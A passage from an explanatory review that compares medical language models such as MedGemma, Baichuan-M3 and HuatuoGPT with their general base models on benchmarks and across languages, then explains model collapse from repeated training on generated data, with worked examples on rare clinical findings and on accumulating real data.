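In May 2026, Warner and colleagues published a comparison of 61 models, including six recent medical ones. They left out older medical models, which they considered badly outdated. They summarize performance with a win rate, which reflects how a model does against the others in the comparison, so a gain of 0.05 doesn't mean five more correct answers in every hundred. The table shows the results on 19 tests with checkable answers.

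| Starting model | Medical model | Win rate, starting model | Win rate, medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Warner and colleagues conclude that medical models beat their general counterparts, and report that the gains hold on most of the datasets. Two of the gains in the table are doubtful. The first is AntAngelMed's gain over Ling Flash, because elsewhere the paper gives their scores as 0.489 and 0.487, which would be practically no gain. The second is Baichuan-M2's lead over Qwen2.5-32B, which could be due to reasoning, since only Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general reasoning model of similar size, scored 0.559, slightly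 higher than Baichuan-M2. The two MedGemma models are therefore the clearest successes.

The results are different for open-ended tasks, where other language models judge the replies. Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.5678, compared with 0.5161 for Qwen3-235B Thinking, and Baichuan-M2 beat Qwen3-30B-A3B by 0.476 to 0.413. HuatuoGPT-3 likewise gave better replies without much more exam knowledge. Baichuan trained both of its models on rubrics, and one of the open-ended tests, HealthBench, is marked with rubrics, so part of their advantage may come from familiarity with that kind of marking. Baichuan-M3 was also noticeably cheaper to run than its starting model because it wrote fewer reasoning tokens.

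These results look better than those of 2024 for several reasons. The Baichuan models were trained with scored replies and simulated patients, whereas most of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested were trained on papers. The 2026 comparison also includes only models that its organisers considered current. Warner and colleagues also used different methods, with one prompt per test for every model, and reported average win rates rather than counting only statistically significant wins.

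They also marked answers more leniently. They had noticed that medical models were more likely than others to fail to follow formatting instructions, so their program accepted an option's letter, its text or both. This seems fair, since the format of an answer doesn't affect whether the diagnosis is correct.

The shared prompt could have biased the results in either direction. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, on Hugging Face, says that medical training may have made the model more sensitive to prompts than Gemma 3. If so, a poorly chosen prompt would have made the gain from adaptation look too small. Repeating the comparison with 110 prompts for each model would show whether the prompt biased the results, but doing so for 61 models would take a lot of computation.

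### MedGemma and medical images

MedGemma is Google's family of open medical models. The first versions, released in 2025, are based on Gemma 3 and have 4 or 27 billion parameters. Most accept images as well as text.

On text, the smaller model's gains depend heavily on the test. A table in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, which AlphaNeural reproduces, compares it with Gemma 3 4B:

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
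|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% |
| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% |
| PubMedQA | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| Medical subjects in MMLU, a general exam | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| AfriMed-QA | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The gains are large on MedQA and MedMCQA, the exam collections that developers most often use for training. On the harder MedXpertQA, MedGemma 4B still does little better than guessing. On AfriMed-QA, the difference is a single question out of the 25 in the test set.

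The MedQA score of the larger model, MedGemma 27B, rose from 74.9% to 87.7%, according to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open-source AI model suite for medical applications*. Google gave the model extra computation while it answered, so medical training may not explain the whole increase.

The evidence for adaptation is stronger for images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that, on tasks held out of training, MedGemma beat Gemma 3 by 2.6% to 10% at answering questions about medical images and by 15.5% to 18.1% at classifying findings on chest X-rays. MedGemma also gained 10.8% on agentic tests, in which a model works through a task in several steps.

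Version 1.5 of the 4-billion-parameter model followed in 2026. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes new training on three-dimensional CT and MRI scans, whole microscope slides of tissue, and series of X-rays taken at different times. ali-maq, in *MedGemma 1.5*, lists the results for all three models:

| Task | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans, seven conditions | 54.5% | 58.2% | 61.1% |
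| MRI scans, ten conditions | 51.1% | 51.3% | 64.7% |
| Photographs of the retina | 14.4% | 64.9% | 76.8% |
| Change between chest X-rays | 59.0% | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Tissue slides (word overlap with a reference) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 49.4 |

The two largest gains came when a model first learned to handle a kind of image. MedGemma 1 was 50 points better than Gemma 3 on photographs of the retina but no better on tissue slides or MRI scans, despite its other medical training. A model evidently doesn't learn to read an unfamiliar kind of image from general medical knowledge. The web contains many medical textbooks and papers but far fewer labelled scans, which may be why adaptation adds more for images than for text.

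However, adapting models to medical images doesn't always work. Jeong and colleagues tested two earlier medical image models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, which had learned mainly from images and captions in papers and textbooks. Neither consistently beat the general model it started from. A score also doesn't show whether a model's reports are good enough to use. Google Research's *MedGemma* says that a radiologist judged 81% of MedGemma 4B's chest X-ray reports accurate enough to lead to similar treatment as the originals. That is encouraging, but the radiologist knew which reports came from the model, and the remaining 19% could include dangerous mistakes.

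Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. The 13.2-point increase doesn't isolate the effect of medical adaptation, because MedGemma 2 started from Gemma 4 and its predecessor from Gemma 3. A fair test would compare the small MedGemma 2 with the small Gemma 4.

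Google compared the larger version of MedGemma 2 with a general model, Gemma 4 26B, on MedAgentBench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks in a medical records system. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MedGemma 2 26B scored 86.3% and Gemma 4 26B scored 81.3%. The published benchmark has 300 tasks, so the gap is about 15 tasks, or 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The gain is plausible, but it could be noticeably smaller in another run.

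### Performance across languages

Adapting a model in one or two languages could make it worse in others. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 general and medical models in 12 languages. They used six sets of questions with fixed answers, translated them with a language model, and had medical experts check samples of the translations.

In one of their results, adaptation appears to have severely harmed a model's performance in Zulu. On MedExpQA, an exam collection originally in Spanish, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B answered 86.4% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 21.6% in Zulu. The Zulu result is about what guessing would score, since each question has four or five options.

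Medical training probably didn't cause most of this gap. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B started from Qwen2.5-72B and had a slightly higher average than that model over all the languages and tests. Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof were difficult for every model in the study, medical or general. General training data contain little text in these languages, and tokenizers often split their words into many small fragments. Translation errors may also have made the Zulu questions harder than the Spanish originals.

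A model's average score could still rise even if it got worse in one language. If a model gained 3 points in 11 languages and lost 10 in Zulu, its average across all 12 would rise by 1.9. To tell whether adaptation made the model worse in Zulu, we would have to compare the two models' Zulu scores.

Some smaller models lost accuracy overall. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B scored below Qwen2.5-7B, although the 8-, 70- and 72-billion-parameter versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 improved, generally by less than 4 points. MedReason-8B and both sizes of OpenBioLLM also scored below the general models that Yang and colleagues compared them with. The OpenBioLLM result is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues compared it with Llama 3.1, while Jeong and colleagues list Llama 3 as its starting model. Part of the deficit could therefore come from the difference between the two versions of Llama.

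MedGemma improved most consistently over its general base model, Gemma 3, with gains in all 12 languages. The smaller model's average rose from 37.7% to 42.0%, and the larger model's from 58.8% to 64.8%. This independent result supports the gains Google reported. But Qwen3-4B, a general model, scored 43.8%, so switching from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3-4B would have raised the average more than medical training did. Teaching general Qwen3 models to reason before answering also added 4.7 to 6.1 points, about as much as MedGemma's medical training.

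The same study suggests that adaptation can reduce language gaps if the training data include the languages. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on medical questions in all 12 languages, and its average score rose from 43.8% to 62.2%. MedGemma 4B's rose from 42.0% to 57.3%. The training questions came largely from the same collections as the test questions, so some of the improvement probably comes from familiarity with the exams. It's unclear how much would carry over to a conversation with a patient in Zulu.

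### General models in late 2026

A medical model can beat its starting model and still be worse than the best general model. In the comparison by Warner and colleagues, Baichuan-M3 was the strongest medical model. It came eighth on checkable questions, with a win rate of 0.598 compared with 0.663 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On open-ended tasks, it came third with 0.568, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.639) and GPT-5.1 (0.624).

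General models have improved since then. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra seems to have caught up with the version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI made for clinicians, although the two scores come from different teams.

HuatuoGPT-3-27B still scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test but lower on MedXpertQA. A developer who needs expert knowledge would probably do better with the strongest general model, if cost and privacy rules allow it.

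Because general models keep improving, adapted models also become outdated sooner. A new general model may arrive before the adaptation is even finished. Developers can repeat the same training on the new model, as Google did with Gemma 4, but they then need to check again whether it still helps. It may not, as Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower on checkable questions than the model it started from.

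### How often studies test current models

A team can run a benchmark on a new model in days, but studies in clinics take much longer to cover new models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time from the release of the newest model a study names to the study's publication. The average grew from about 4 months at the beginning of 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

Some growth in the models' average age was inevitable, because a model family with no new releases gets older every month. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average age would have reached about 33 months. They avoided a little over half of that increase by switching to newer models.

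Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence about patients, but the typical trial tested a model that was 21 months old. Among trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. When trials tested a family still under development, the model was no older than in other studies, so slow research doesn't seem to be the main reason trials test old models. This comparison includes only 22 trials, but it suggests that researchers could get more current evidence by choosing newer models when they design a trial.

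The model version was also missing from half of the tr. reports. A result reported only as "ChatGPT" is hard to apply to a later model, and impossible to repeat once the company has withdrawn the version tested.

There is even less evidence for adapted models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 15,506 mentions of models. Medical models such as MedGemma, Meditron and HuatuoGPT made up 1.6% of these, and no more than 2.6% in any quarter. If they appeared in randomised trials at the same rate, about one of the 58 trials that named a model would have named a medical one. So the claim that medical adaptation improves care has hardly been tested, even where adaptation clearly improves scores.

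### When adaptation pays

The case for adaptation is strongest when a hospital or clinic has to run the model itself. *AI Models for Medicine*, from heise online, points out that a 4-billion-parameter model can run on computers inside a hospital or practice, which means patient data need not leave the building. The strongest general models are usually available only through a company's servers, so the alternative is another small model, and small models have more to gain from medical training. Developers should still try several general models first, because Qwen3-4B, which has no medical adaptation, outscored MedGemma 4B across languages.

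Running a model locally can require further changes that need separate testing. A compressed version of MedGemma 2 takes up 4 to 5 gigabytes and runs offline on a phone. Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for this version, so the 82.3% on MedQA may not apply to it. MedGemma 2 also has a more restrictive licence than Gemma 4, which could matter to a company that wants to sell a product based on it.

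Medical images are the other strong case for adaptation, especially types of scan the general model has rarely seen. A developer can check this by testing the general model on only a few hundred labelled images. If it does little better than guessing, as Gemma 3 apparently did with photographs of the retina, adaptation could help a lot.

The gains of HuatuoGPT and Baichuan on open-ended tasks suggest that adaptation can also change how a model conducts a consultation, but this depends on training specifically for consultations. Google says on the MedGemma 1.5 card that it has not evaluated or optimised the model for multi-turn conversations, so MedGemma's good exam scores are no reason to expect it to take a patient's history well.

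Adapting a strong general model is harder to justify for written medical knowledge. The gains are often small, and the next general model may match them without adaptation. A developer could first spend a day improving the prompt, which costs far less than training and may help just as much.

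## How repeated training on generated data causes model collapse

When each student model generates the training data for the next one, the losses from distillation can build up into model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens, and the first HuatuoGPT paper cited its 2023 version.

Each round of generating data and training a new model on it is called a generation. In early collapse, the models lose information about the tails of the original data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. Medical developers could create this loop unintentionally. A hospital might let a model draft its notes and later train a replacement on those notes, or a research group might use one version of its model to write training answers for the next.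 *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that starting from a pre-trained model doesn't prevent this loop, because developers can repeat fine-tuning on generated data just as they can repeat pre-training.

### Three errors that build up

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a finite dataset leaves out some rare cases by chance. This error would disappear if the dataset were infinitely large.

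Limited expressiveness means the model can't represent the data correctly even with unlimited examples. Suppose half the patients in a clinic have too little thyroid hormone and half have too much. A model that can only fit a single bell curve will treat a normal level as the most common one, although hardly any patient has it. If this were the only source of error, it would arise only in the first generation, because the next model can represent whatever the first one produced.

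The third source of error is imperfect training. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, or the loss may give little weight to mistakes that matter. More data doesn't fix either problem.

These errors compound because each model learns from its predecessor's output as if it were real data. If the first model generates records with half the true rate of a disease, the second has no real patient data to correct the mistake. A more expressive model may help by fitting the data better, but it may also fit the accidental gaps and oddities of the generated data more closely.

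### A rare finding in 2,000 records

Sampling error alone is enough to remove a rare finding. Suppose a finding occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 2,000 records. The probability that none of them contains the finding is

$$0.999^{2000}\approx 13.5\%$$

Suppose a finding is missing from the generated data. If the developer discards the original records and the next model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, that model assigns the finding a probability of zero, and later models trained only on its output cannot recover it.

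A finding that survives the first generation is still at risk. The 2,000 records contain two cases on average, but a particular set may contain one or four, and the next model takes that as the true rate. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how the risk grows. For a rare finding with $m$ expected cases in the first generated dataset, the probability that it has vanished after $k$ generations is close to

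$$e^{-m g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}$$

| Expected cases in 2,000 records | Lost after 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 39% | 54% | 71% |
| 20 | almost never | 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |

Rare kinds of record therefore disappear first, because the time a kind takes to disappear grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. After enough generations, only one kind of record remains in the dataset. The probability that any particular kind is the one left equals its original share, so the finding in this example has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

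Unlike this simple counter, a real language model gives some probability to words that its latest training data lacked, and it may retain information about a disease from pre-training, so a lost finding could return. But developers often generate text at a low temperature, which makes rare words rarer. If a single word determined whether a record mentioned the finding, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the finding's rate from 0.1% to about 0.005%. The chance of losing it in the first generation would be 90%.

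### A measurement that loses its extremes

Models of numerical data collapse in a similar way. For example, the results of a blood test might follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. A model estimates the mean and variance from 100 results and generates 100 new results from the fitted curve. The next model is then fitted to those new results.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a curve, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

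$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2_{k+1}\,\big|\,\hat\sigma^2_k\big]=\Big(1-\frac{1}{100}\Big)\hat\sigma^2_k$$

The expected variance after $k$ generations is therefore $0.99^k$ times the original, and it halves in about 69 generations.

Once the variance has halved, if the mean hasn't moved, the share of results more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 45,000. The share within one original standard deviation rises from 68% to 84%. A doctor who looked at a few typical records would probably notice nothing, though the extreme values are often the ones that call for urgent treatment.

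Correcting the bias in the variance estimate doesn't prevent collapse. With the correction, the average variance over many repetitions of the experiment stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one repetition shrinks to zero with probability 1. It shrinks because successive changes multiply. A 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of the original variance, even though the average change is zero. A few repetitions with very large variances keep the average constant.

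The same effect makes the figure of 69 generations too optimistic for the uncorrected estimate, since the variance halves in about 34 generations in a typical repetition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study single repetitions rather than averages, because developers of large models can't afford to train many times.

More data slows the process. With 10,000 results per generation, the expected variance takes about 6,900 generations to halve. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow in these simple models when each generation has many samples. For a rare disease, however, the relevant sample size is the number of cases of that disease, which can be small even in a very large dataset.

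### The experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested for model collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the training text and had it write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original dataset. They continued to the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

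When the training data included none of the original text, later models performed worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. In another variant, each generation's data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. This suggests that a little real data helps a lot, but the variants also differed in training length. Models in the second variant went through their training data ten times, compared with five in the first.

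One example starts from a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continues with muddled but relevant text about church architecture. The ninth-generation model lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, so the output was becoming more typical. But later models also began to produce sequences that the original model would almost never have produced. A medical model that changed in the same way would mention rare diseases less often and make more errors that no doctor would make.

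The models generated their text with beam search, which makes the cause of the collapse harder to identify. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one, so it removes unlikely text by design, whereas the rare finding in the 2,000 records disappeared by chance. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss would remain with ordinary random sampling. Beam search also often produces repetitive phrases, but these weren't the whole explanation, since penalizing repetition roughly doubled perplexity and didn't prevent collapse.

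The experiment may also understate the problem because every generation received prompts from the original articles, which kept bringing the models back to real topics. A medical model that generates its own fictional patients doesn't have prompts like these.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies usually discarded the old data at each generation, even though text on the internet doesn't disappear when a company trains a new model. They called this method replacement and compared it with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data and everything generated since.

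The proof concerns linear regression. Suppose a model predicts a blood test result $y$ from a vector $x$ of $d$ measurements of a patient, and the true relation is $y=x\cdot w^*+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights $w^*$ from $T$ patients with real results. It then generates new results for the same patients, adding fresh noise, and the next model learns from these results.

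Let $e_n$ be the error that the noise in batch $n$ would cause if a model trained on that batch alone. Under replacement, the new weights are the old ones plus this error:

$$\hat w_n=\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$$

Under accumulation, the new batch is only $1/n$ of the data, and the rest still leads to the old weights:

$$\hat w_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1}+\frac1n\big(\hat w_{n-1}+e_n\big)=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

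The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. This gives

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

With 10 measurements, 111 patients and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 if each generation's data replaces the earlier data and 0.163 if it is added to the earlier data. With accumulation, the error can never exceed 0.1645.

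Accumulation works partly because the developer keeps the old data, not only because the dataset grows. If the developer discards the old data but generates a dataset $n$ times as large at generation $n$, the sum contains $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$. The error then grows like the logarithm of $n$ and would reach 0.52 after 100 generations.

The proof assumes that the true relation is linear, that the measurements are independent and equally variable, and that there are more patients than measurements. It also assumes that the patients' measurements stay real and that the model generates only the test results. An unusual patient therefore can't vanish from the data, so the proof doesn't address the loss of rare cases.

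Accumulation protects the finding in the earlier example, at least in the simple counting model. If two of the original 2,000 records contain the finding and the developer never deletes them, its share can't reach zero. The share would still rise or fall as generated records joined the pool, typically by a little over half its original value.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test loss rose with each generation under replacement, and rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Under accumulation it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from a model.)

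Results for molecules were similar, but for images of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error without stopping it. The later image models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The average error could look acceptable even when less common features had disappeared.

Replacing real data with generated data may also be a more realistic scenario in medicine than on the open internet. A hospital may have to delete records after a fixed period or when a research agreement ends. When privacy rules protect the real records, a group may receive only generated ones and never have the originals.

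### What accumulation doesn't guarantee

A limit on the error is a fairly weak guarantee. In the regression example, 100 batches of real data from different patients would reduce the error from 0.1 to about 0.0009. Accumulating one real batch and 99 generated ones instead raises it to 0.163, so the model is slightly worse despite being trained on 100 times as much data.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when generated data are systematically different from real data. They also used linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. If $n$ is the total number of examples, $p$ the generated share and $c^2$ the mismatch between the two sources, the error is approximately

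$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. With $d=10$ and both $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ equal to 1, a generated share of 1% sets a floor of 0.0001. The two terms are equal at 100,000 examples, and beyond that, adding more data of the same mixture helps little.

A simpler case shows where the square comes from. In an earlier example, 60% of patients with one complaint had gastroenteritis, but the teacher model diagnosed it 80% of the time. A model trained on equal amounts of real and teacher-generated data would learn a rate of 70%, and more data in the same proportions would only make that estimate more precise. Its error of 10 percentage points is half the mismatch between the two sources, so the squared error is a quarter of the squared mismatch. At the first HuatuoGPT's generated share of 58%, the learned rate would be 71.6%.

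This result is compatible with the proof for accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error doesn't grow forever, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it may not fall to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 on mixtures of simple stories and stories generated by another GPT-2. Even moderate shares of generated text slowed the improvement from extra training data. This supports the practical concern but doesn't settle it, because they expected a plateau but didn't observe one.

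The formula also suggests that generated data can help when real data are scarce. Suppose a developer has 100 real cases of a disease and can generate 100 more with a mismatch of $c^2=0.1$. Keeping $d=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, adding the generated cases reduces the error from about 0.10 to 0.075. Adding 10,000 generated cases to 10,000 real ones raises it from 0.001 to about 0.026. The mismatch is the same in both examples, but with 10,000 real cases the error is already so small that the mismatch adds more error than the extra data remove.

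*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments that a small amount of generated data could lower the test loss when real data were scarce, but any amount raised it when real data were plentiful. Generated data may therefore help with rare diseases, where real cases are scarce, but a teacher model's output probably also differs more from real cases when the disease was rare in its training data.

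They also confirmed the benefit of accumulation in more settings. For a Gaussian with $n$ samples per generation, the expected variance settles at

$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

With 100 samples, accumulating data across generations preserves 98.4% of the original variance, whereas replacing the data each generation eventually reduces the variance to almost nothing. Repeatedly fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 examples per generation increased the loss under replacement but not under accumulation.

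Accumulation makes each training run larger than the last, which few developers can afford. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. The loss was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. Unlike replacement, this method also keeps records of rare findings in the pool, so a later model can learn from a record that an earlier model's sample left out. The average loss doesn't show this advantage.

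Even full accumulation can fail. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that for any sample size, there is some family of distributions for which the first fitted model is very accurate but the second has a non-negligible chance of being badly wrong, despite training on all the original data. The example is artificial because the family can be tailored to the sample size, but it shows that keeping the original data isn't sufficient to prevent collapse without some assumption about how well behaved the model is.

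### Eight meanings of collapse

This dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse in *Position* and found eight definitions, several of which conflict. The table applies each definition to a model that writes medical cases.

| What counts as collapse | Medical illustration |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | The cases become useless |
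| Average error rises at all | The cases are slightly less realistic than with real data alone |
| Average error grows without limit | Every generation is worse than the one before |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Every patient has nearly the same illness |
| More data helps less than it should | A million extra cases barely improve the model |
| Distinct groups vanish or merge | Type 1 and type 2 diabetes blur into one disease |
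| Rare cases vanish | No patient has a blocked intestinal artery |
| Invented cases appear | Patients have combinations of findings that never occur |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse because they define collapse differently. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues required the error to keep growing, so they cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

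A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define it as the loss of the tails, followed by the loss of resemblance to the original data. Their theorem about Gaussians also shows that the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the fitted mean, which moves further from the original with each generation, rather than from the disappearing tails. In the experiment with OPT-125m, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. It didn't grow without limit, but the new and improbable text counts as collapse under the last definition in the table.

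For a medical model, the loss of rare cases, the merging of distinct diseases and the appearance of invented cases matter most, because each could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Average error doesn't measure any of them well. Developers should also care whether extra data still helps, since that determines whether generating more is worth the cost. This last definition of collapse goes back to *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which studied how generated data changes the rate at which models improve with size and training data.

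Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error for the largest models, as long as real and generated data accumulate. They expect some of the tail to disappear, but can't say how much or how fast. They also note that studies have linked accumulation only to average error, so its effect on the other kinds of collapse is still unknown.

Total collapse, in which only one outcome remains, can take far longer than the loss of one rare outcome from a small dataset. In a simple counting model with as much text as the public internet, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. The finding expected twice in 2,000 records, however, is more likely than not to vanish within five generations.

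### A single round at large scale

Most of these experiments used small models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, ranging from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They studied only one round of training, so their results show how generated text affects a new model but not how losses compound over repeated rounds.

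The natural text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, generated three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in the clear style of an encyclopedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from keywords and outlines based on the pages. For each kind, the team compared natural text alone, generated text alone, and mixtures with one third or two thirds generated text.

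| Training text | Result compared with natural text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbook chapters only | Clearly higher loss |
| One third textbook chapters | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook chapters | Higher loss |

Kang and colleagues regard the results as mixed evidence on model collapse. Training on rewritten text did not visibly degrade the model, which contradicts the idea that all generated text makes a model worse. Training on textbook-style text, however, did show patterns that theories of collapse predict. This is probably because rewriting starts from a real page, with its own topic and details, while the generator supplies most of the content of a textbook chapter.

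In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rewritten text seemed to converge on 30%. The best share of textbook text was often below 5% for smaller models and datasets. The 30% figure is approximate because the search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

Larger generators didn't necessarily write better training data. Text from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but using a 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain. The 70-billion-parameter version did consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter one on pages rewritten in the encyclopedia style. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for larger generators. It reports that adding more varied prompts stopped helping at about 20 billion tokens, and its authors always mixed generated text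 with the original to avoid collapse.

The large gain from rewriting may not carry over to medicine. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, which have much more clutter for rewriting to remove than a medical textbook does. They also measured average loss on general English text, so they could have missed a decline in knowledge of rare subjects. The generated text did contain a slightly narrower range of words than the web pages.

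Their results are still relevant to HuatuoGPT-II, whose developers turned a whole medical corpus into questions and answers. Mixing original text with question-and-answer text worked better than using question-and-answer text alone, which suggests that keeping some original passages might have helped HuatuoGPT-II. The comparison is loose because HuatuoGPT-II started from a model that had already trained on natural text.

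In other pre-training experiments, however, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that performance fell as the share of generated text rose (*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*). This doesn't necessarily contradict the textbook results, which show that performance depends heavily on the kind of text.

### Fresh real data in every generation

Each generation's training data can include real records, either kept from earlier or newly collected. Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Theoretical Perspective* that a constant share of real data ensures convergence for one simplified use of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Convergence means that the models stabilize, but they may stabilize at the wrong result.

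Suppose each generation's model overstates the rate of gastroenteritis by 2 percentage points compared with its training data, and a share $\alpha$ of that data is fresh and real. The rest comes from the previous model. If $b_k$ is the total error after $k$ generations, then

$$b_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\,b_k+2,\qquad\text{which settles at } \frac{2}{\alpha}$$

The error settles at 4 percentage points when half the data is real and at 20 when only 10% is, so in the second case a true rate of 60% becomes 80%. Without any real data, the error grows by 2 points per generation until the model diagnoses everyone with gastroenteritis. A small share of real data can therefore stop the error from growing but still leave the model too biased to use.

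*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses this kind of loop for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Each generation is trained on a fixed share of fresh real data mixed with the previous model's output. The paper separates four sources of error. One is truncation, which means stopping the mathematical process early, as every practical system has to do. The paper finds that truncation alone is enough to make the models drift away from the real data.

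Before training, developers of diagnostic models often screen out measurements that seem unrelated to the disease. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines whether repeatedly generated labels can make this screening discard measurements that do matter. The final model can't use a discarded measurement, however well developers train the model. The paper also cites work from 2026 in which biased selection of samples sped up collapse. This is a concern for medical filters that keep only answers a teacher gets right, because they tend to drop the hard cases. A good filter may instead slow collapse, since *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that an outside checker can supply information lost through repeated training.

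Nearly all this research trains a model on the output of its own earlier versions. Medical developers more often train on the output of another company's model, which may itself have learned from text generated by several others. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little earlier research on the long-term effects of models training on each other's output. Models with different gaps in their knowledge might fill in each other's gaps, but if they all learned from the same few teacher models, they are likely to have lost information about the same rare diseases.

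## Retraining on generated clinical records: experiments

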